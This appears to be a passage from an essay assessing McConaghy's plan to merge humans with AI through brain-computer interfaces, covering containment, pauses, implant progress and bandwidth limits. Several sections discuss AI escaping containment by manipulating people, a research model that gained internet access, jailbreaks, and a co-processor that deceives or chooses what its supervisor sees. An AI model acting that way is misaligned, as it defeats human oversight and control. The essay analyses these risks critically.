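Computing power is not intelligence, though. Carlsmith stressed that the hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, also converts computing power into brains, but only "as a rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds". Sharma adds that chips doing real work fall well short of their advertised peak. Counting operations can also miss much of the growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power over the same year.

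A group of 17,500 people is also not the same as one person who is 17,500 times as clever. The comparison with ants holds only if an AI understands things people cannot, but the chip count is only evidence that there could be a great deal of AI. That may be enough to worry about, since a large and cheap workforce could displace people without being cleverer than they are.

### Replacement, containment and alignment

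One response to superintelligence is to let it replace humanity as the next stage of evolution, a view McConaghy attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page. McConaghy, who worked on evolutionary algorithms for years, thinks this replacement could well happen, but he objects that "humanity wants a role in the future". A defender of Page's view could answer that this is a preference and that what matters is whether good minds exist, whoever they descend from. But people don't need a theory to justify not wanting to be replaced. McConaghy is also closer to Page than he first appears, since he hopes that some of the next century's minds will have a human history and doesn't insist on human bodies.

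Others would keep the AI in a cage and unplug it if it misbehaved. McConaghy replies that a superintelligence would already have spread itself over many computers, as Bitcoin has. He thinks a better cage would not help, because people are gullible. He cites the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who got into computer systems by phoning employees, telling them a sad story and asking for a password. Rutt, who had hacked phones and computers in his youth, said all his real successes had come from fooling people.

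This assumes that the AI gets out before anyone notices, which a cage is meant to prevent. Designers can also make sure that no single gullible employee can open it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a research model gained limited internet access, after which the company paused its most advanced training. It now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. People were able to repair the containment after it failed, but a superintelligence might not give them the chance, so containment seems more useful for the models that come before one.

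Developers can also add safeguards to a finished model, such as filters that block dangerous answers. McConaghy dismisses this because of "endless jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Imperfect safeguards are still worth having against ordinary misuse, since getting past them takes time and skill. But his objection holds for a superintelligence, against which they offer little protection because it would presumably find their flaws faster than any user.

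In his slides, McConaghy responds to the proposal to "get an AGI to solve it" with a picture of a clown. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the tasks people can.) Presumably he means that people would have to trust the first AI before they could rely on it to make the next one safe. That is a fair worry, but the proposal is less silly than he implies. An AI at roughly human level could propose ways to align a slightly stronger one, and people could check its work while they still understood it. But the checking gets harder with each stronger AI.

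McConaghy relies on a similar idea in the one answer he leaves partly open, aligning the AI while it grows. He asks whether people could align something a thousand times smarter than themselves and answers, "Start with 1x." He means that people should begin with an AI about as capable as they are and keep it aligned as it improves. His experience with circuits is a reason for caution, since an AI that behaves well at human level may reveal a missing rule only at ten times that level.

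McConaghy's bci/acc also starts with a weak computer and strengthens it gradually, but with a human brain attached. If gradual growth keeps an AI aligned without the brain, the brain interface isn't needed for safety. If it doesn't, McConaghy has to show that connecting the AI to a brain would make gradual growth work.

### Slowing down or speeding up

McConaghy rejects slowing AI down because he sees "no actual brakes". Everyone would have to slow down, and a single defector could dominate the rest. He thinks the United States and China are in a race in which neither will give way, and he points out that nuclear weapons still exist after decades of disarmament talks. Rutt agreed, recalling that a 2023 open letter had called for a pause and nothing had happened.

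OpenAI paused twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its training, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after the internet incident. The two pauses totalled less than a month, and neither bound any other company. They show that a leading developer can stop when it has a specific fault to repair, but McConaghy's claim was about getting everybody to stop.

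Governments have not agreed on anything of that kind. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). None of these is a limit on speed, and Britain plans to pursue the compact only during its G20 presidency in 2027.

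Slowing AI development may be easier than McConaghy allows. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The United States could therefore slow down somewhat without immediately losing its lead, and inspectors could find the biggest sites from space. Smaller sites would be harder to find, and on Liang's figures the largest sites hold only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The nuclear comparison also offers some hope, since treaties and other cuts have reduced the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000.

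McConaghy also objects that governments would use safety as a pretext for surveillance, so AI would keep advancing in groups they control. He argues, too, that a delay solves nothing by itself. Rutt gave the usual reply, which he associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people need the extra years to find a solution. This good reply also applies to McConaghy's own solution. He admits that humans are losing the race and says he would welcome more time. A slower AI industry would give BCIs longer to catch up, so he has his own reasons to want a slowdown, even if he doubts that anyone will bring one about.

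Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that people should speed up technology, including AI, and spread it widely. McConaghy told Rutt that bci/acc is part of e/acc. He likes the idea of millions of AIs keeping one another in check, as the branches of the US government do, and he thinks e/acc is realistic about markets. But he objects in his slides that spreading AI to everyone "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking". These positions are compatible if he shares the movement's attitude but thinks its plan is incomplete. A balance of power among AIs may stop any one of them from ruling the others, but people could still lose their influence to AIs as a group. Assadi's case for AI property rights could solve this problem for e/acc, but only if someone can answer Filan's doubt about people who produce nothing of value.

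Vitalik Buterin's variant, d/acc, which favours speeding up defensive and decentralized technologies, is the closest of these positions to McConaghy's. In the 2023 essay that introduced it, Buterin argued that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can police every small group with a few graphics processors. He thought people working with tools in their hands could not keep up with a superintelligence, so he proposed BCIs as a first step, to cut the delay between brain and computer from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps mind uploading much later. Buterin treats BCIs as one part of a broad programme of defence, whereas McConaghy makes them the main plan and wants them in millions of heads within the decade.

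## How the merger with AI is meant to work, and where it may fail

In McConaghy's plan, a human brain continually corrects the computer as it grows. This depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and computer each second. He wrote about bandwidth in 2016 and still regards it as the main limit on what people could gain from a merger.

### From a tenth of a brain to a thousand brains

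The process McConaghy described on The Jim Rutt Show begins by connecting a brain to a silicon co-processor, a computer that he hopes will become part of the person. The co-processor starts with about a tenth of the brain's computing power, so the brain stays in charge. The brain approves or disapproves of what the co-processor does, and the co-processor adjusts. He compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones they prefer. In his process, one person would train one machine in real time.

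Engineers then raise the bandwidth and the computing power together. McConaghy says a powerful computer on a slow connection would feel like a separate being and might develop goals of its own. The silicon side matches the brain's power, then grows to ten, a hundred and finally a thousand times that. By then most of the person's thinking happens in silicon. When the body is dying, the person disconnects the biological brain, a step McConaghy likens to clipping a fingernail. He put this at age 90 when talking to Rutt and at 94 in another podcast, *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*.

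McConaghy uses a figure of 20 petaflops per person. At that rate, matching a tenth of a brain's computing power would take about two Nvidia H100 chips, which together draw some 1,400 watts. Matching a thousand brains would take 20,000 chips. Unless chips become far more efficient, even the first co-processor will sit outside the body, probably in a data centre that somebody else runs.

### Implants first or gadgets first

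A mass merger requires working technology, permission from regulators and people who want it. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, starts with the engineering by putting electrodes into the brains of paralysed people. It seeks approval for medical use and leaves persuading healthy people for later. McConaghy proposes starting instead with headsets and glasses that need no surgery. The technology would be weaker, but regulators would have few objections, and a popular product would get millions of people used to the idea. Users would then ask for more bandwidth until only implants, or optogenetics (which uses light to control genetically altered neurons), could supply it.

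In his *bci/acc* slides, McConaghy suggests several such products. "Sming", or silent messaging, lets people compose a text with their eyes, brain signals or tiny throat movements, and the recipient reads it as subtitles on a pair of glasses. Another is searchable memory, in which glasses record what the wearer sees and the wearer can later call up a clip without touching anything. A third is a conversation in pictures, in which one person has an AI create an image and sends it to a friend, who replies with another.

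McConaghy told Rutt that typing by thought was decades old, and that Stephen Hawking had written books by EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. He was wrong about Hawking, who wrote by pressing a switch by hand and later, when his hand became too weak, by twitching a cheek muscle, which an infrared sensor on his glasses detected.

McConaghy also hopes near-infrared light, which can track blood flow just inside the skull, will let a device pick up a picture someone imagines. The best-known experiments in reconstructing pictures used MRI scanners, and mostly recorded people who were looking at an image, not imagining one. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond to brain activity, which is slow for a conversation. And if an AI fills in most of a picture from a vague signal, the recipient will see details the sender never imagined.

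Rutt had bought Google's smart glasses, found no use for them and given them away. He doubted that anyone would wear a device on their face to send slow text messages. McConaghy agreed that a product would have to be five or ten times better than a phone in some respect, and hoped that dozens of companies would try different ideas.

McConaghy expects regulators to allow implants for healthy people eventually. In his view, they spend 95 percent of their attention on whether a device is safe for a particular ailment and 5 percent on the risk that AI poses to everyone. He predicts that either Western governments will allow the implants because of that risk or "hungry smaller nations will do it first." But regulators would first need to believe that implants reduce the risk, which is disputed.

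### What the devices can do

Brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery are still poor at reading language. In 2025, Meta's Brain2Qwerty project recorded people's brain activity while they typed and tried to infer the letters. With EEG, it got about 67 percent of the characters wrong. Magnetic sensors cut this to 32 percent, but the scanner weighs about half a ton and needs a shielded room. Because the volunteers were physically typing, the results don't show whether the method would work without movement.

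Implants do much better. By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 patients, and the fastest reported typing speed was 40 words a minute, according to Live in the Future. In its first patient, some of the electrode threads pulled out of place, and new software recovered only part of the loss. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven people had their operations in London in the last three months of 2025.

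In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin a "pivotal" trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that there have been more than 30 participants so far and that the implant is still experimental.

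Other implants decode speech from the signals the brain sends when a person tries to talk. In 2023 one system reached 62 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong. Casey Harrell, who can move almost no part of his body, now talks through an implant (Cassella 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*). Researchers working with him reported in 2025 that he averaged about 56 words a minute at home and the system got about 99 percent of words right in tests.

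Paradromics (2026), a rival of Neuralink, announced in September that its first speech patient had chatted with her grandchildren by phone. That same month, NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) described an implant that gives an avatar a voice and moves its upper body. Neuralink has also turned imagined speech into audible words, but it has yet to publish peer-reviewed data (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

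A rate of 56 words a minute is an enormous gain for these patients, but it offers a healthy person nothing, since ordinary talk runs at about 150. Mass use is also a long way off. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* (2026) calls the need to collect training data from each patient a major barrier. Carolina Aguilar, who runs a competitor of Neuralink, said in The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push* that "high-volume" production realistically means hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands. To get from 30 people to a million by early 2034, the late end of McConaghy's range for superintelligence, the number would have to more than quadruple every year.

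### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

McConaghy says he thinks much faster than he can talk, so a faster link should release abilities that language holds back. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this belief the "Musk illusion", because Musk gives the same reason for Neuralink. They measure how much information people handle in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so an expert typist produces

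2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

They find rates of that order across a century of experiments, from memorizing cards to playing video games. Christophe Coupé and colleagues got a higher figure for speech in 2019. They multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. Languages with 5 bits per syllable are spoken faster than languages with 8, and all 17 languages they studied came out near 39 bits per second. Their method accounts only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the one-bit estimate for English uses much more context. This difference explains a good part of the gap.

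| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Neuralink typing, 40 words a minute | 3 |
| Harrell's speech implant, 56 words a minute | 5 |
| Expert typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Following an English talk, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

*The two implant figures apply the typist's formula to the reported speeds.*

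Even Paradromics, which sells high-bandwidth implants, accepts that human thought is slow. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the company, puts the limit at under 50 bits per second.

If thinking takes time T, expressing the result takes time E, and a new link makes expression k times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

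(T + E) ÷ (T + E/k).

Zheng and Meister mention a record-holder who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent studying it first. A brain-computer link that turned the cube 100 times faster than hands would make the whole task 2.29 times faster, and one that turned it 1,000 times faster would make it only 2.32 times faster. McConaghy promises at least 100 times more bandwidth in one set of slides and 1,000 times more in another, but on these figures nearly all of the benefit would come long before that.

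However, all these rates come from people acting through their bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects diminishing returns from extra electrodes but leaves open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain. McConaghy could also reply that he wants to tap the brain's internal traffic, which is far heavier than speech. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres, and most people feel like one person. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. A thousand times as many would still be only about 1/200 of the number of fibres, and nobody knows how to make the connected computer behave like half a brain.

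mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, objects that bonobos see, hear and move their hands with roughly human bandwidth, and that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." The difference lies in how the brain is built. This is a good argument against expecting a faster link to make the brain itself cleverer. But McConaghy adds a second machine that does much of the thinking. His difficulty is whether a slow brain can supervise it.

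### Supervising something a thousand times as powerful

Suppose a brain can review one decision a second, and that the co-processor also makes one a second when the two are equally powerful. If its decisions multiply with its computing power, then at a thousand times the brain's power the brain reviews 0.1 percent of them and leaves 99.9 percent unchecked. The chance that random checks catch a fault at least once, if it occurs m times, is

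1 − 0.999^m,

which passes one half only when m reaches 693. A bad habit would therefore come to light eventually, but a single disastrous act almost certainly would not. The co-processor might instead use its power to think harder about the same number of decisions. The brain could then look at every decision without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

McConaghy's plan doesn't require the brain to check everything, since chatbots also learn from ratings on a small share of their answers. An implant might even detect the brain's reaction to a mistake before the person could put it into words. But Jiang warns that a machine can decode signals the person hasn't endorsed. People prepare words they decide not to say and have impulses they reject, so somebody has to confirm what a signal meant, which takes time. The co-processor could pick out the decisions that deserve attention, but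 then it would be choosing what its own supervisor sees.

In the interview, McConaghy expected direct feedback to work until the silicon co-processor was as powerful as the brain, or perhaps two or five times as powerful. Beyond that, up to a thousand times as powerful, he relied on the idea that a co-processor that had developed alongside a person should continue to share that person's aims. The brain interface would therefore help most while the co-processor was weak, when it would be easiest to supervise anyway.

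### Would a hostile AI use the link?

Rutt pointed out that an ASI which can manipulate people with words could do much more with direct access to their neurons. McConaghy replied that a person would exchange far more information with their own co-processor than the co-processor exchanged with the outside world. He argued that if the co-processor really is part of the person, the idea of it hacking them makes no sense. He conceded that it might only pretend to be part of the person to gain access.

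The difference in bandwidth is weak protection, because malicious software can be very small. A safer implant would read from the brain but be unable to write to it, and the user would see the results on a screen. The co-processor could still deceive its user, as any AI can, but it could not stimulate neurons. But McConaghy wants data to flow both ways, and a read-only implant would be a much looser merger than the one he describes.

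### Racing against AI that has no brain to wait for

Rutt thought people merged with AI might fall far behind independent AI, which doesn't have to stay in step with a human brain. McConaghy accepted this risk. He hopes that people will start out controlling nearly all the money, energy and chips, while an AI that has only just reached human level will control very little. If enough people merge, they can use that head start to keep up.

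But the owners of those resources are already using them for independent AI. By McConaghy's measure, giving a million people a thousand brains' worth of silicon each would take 20 billion H100s, about 450 times the world's supply in July 2026. The same chips could run AI without the cost of surgery.

Rutt then offered McConaghy a hopeful precedent from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers kept beating computers playing alone for about 18 years, by Rutt's estimate. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Today a human partner no longer improves a good program's play. Rutt suggested that the period when humans working with AI outperform AI alone might last only 1.8 years.

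McConaghy saw a parallel in chip design, where his early software got further once he gave the engineers more control. People still knew things about the world that weren't in the software, and a person still had to release the tens of millions of dollars needed to manufacture the chip. He thought such partnerships might give people more time. People will probably stay useful for longer in chip design than in chess, where the rules contain everything that matters. Yet in both partnerships, people contributed their judgement through a screen and a keyboard and didn't need an implant.

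### Is the silicon side still you?

McConaghy writes "Remember, it's all still you!" beside a picture of the silicon side outgrowing the brain. He argues that people are "natural-born cyborgs" who come to feel that a bicycle or a keyboard is part of their body. (The phrase is the philosopher Andy Clark's, though McConaghy credited it to Jonathan Haidt.) But a bicycle doesn't think, and nobody expects to survive as one, so the comparison doesn't show that the silicon side would still be the same person.

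McConaghy told Rutt that the silicon side might come to feel more like a child than like oneself, and that it would insist it was the same person whether or not that was true, so its claim would not be evidence either way. Whether the person survives the last step, disconnecting the brain, depends on what a person is. If continuity of memories, character and plans is enough, the silicon side might qualify. If a person is a living body, or a stream of experience that silicon may not have, then disconnecting the brain is death, and a different being continues under the same name. The plan doesn't force anyone to disconnect a healthy brain, so people could put off that decision. But someone who regards the silicon side as a different being has no reason to hand it their life's work in the meantime.

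### Keys to one's own thoughts

McConaghy considers privacy the biggest obstacle to mass adoption of implants. Thoughts that pass through a device could reach governments, companies, criminals or a jealous partner. He uses the term "cognitive liberty" for the freedom to keep one's thoughts private. Under the slogan "Not your keys, not your thoughts," he extends Ocean's approach to data and argues that people should hold the cryptographic keys to their own brain recordings.

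Keys would protect stored recordings from anyone who copied them. They offer less protection for a live signal, because the decoder has to read it in usable form, and whoever controls the decoder or the data centre may be able to read it too. A court or an employer could also press people to unlock their recordings. McConaghy told Rutt that he had no complete solution.

Decoding brain activity already poses a privacy problem. In 2025 a Stanford-led team decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, though it got 26 to 54 percent of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large. The system could also pick up numbers a volunteer was counting silently. As a safeguard, the team kept the decoder off until the user imagined a password, which the system recognized more than 98 percent of the time. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024.

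### People who do not merge

McConaghy says that anyone who prefers to stay biological could do so. But if his comparison with ants holds, merged humans might have little respect for those who do. Merged humans would remember life before merging, and many would have parents or children who had not merged, which is some reassurance. But they would also have trained their co-processors on their own reactions, including greed and contempt, and people have often treated the powerless badly even without extra intelligence.

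The choice to get an implant might not stay voluntary for long either. McConaghy counts on competition to spread the technology, since consumers will want to keep up with people who already have implants, but this would also put pressure on people who don't want one. Competition would also favour the rich. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, computing power equal to a tenth of a brain costs about $35,000 a year to run around the clock, and the equivalent of a thousand brains costs about $350 million. Prices will fall, but people who couldn't afford to join until later would start with a tenth of a brain's worth of computing power when others already had a thousand brains' worth.
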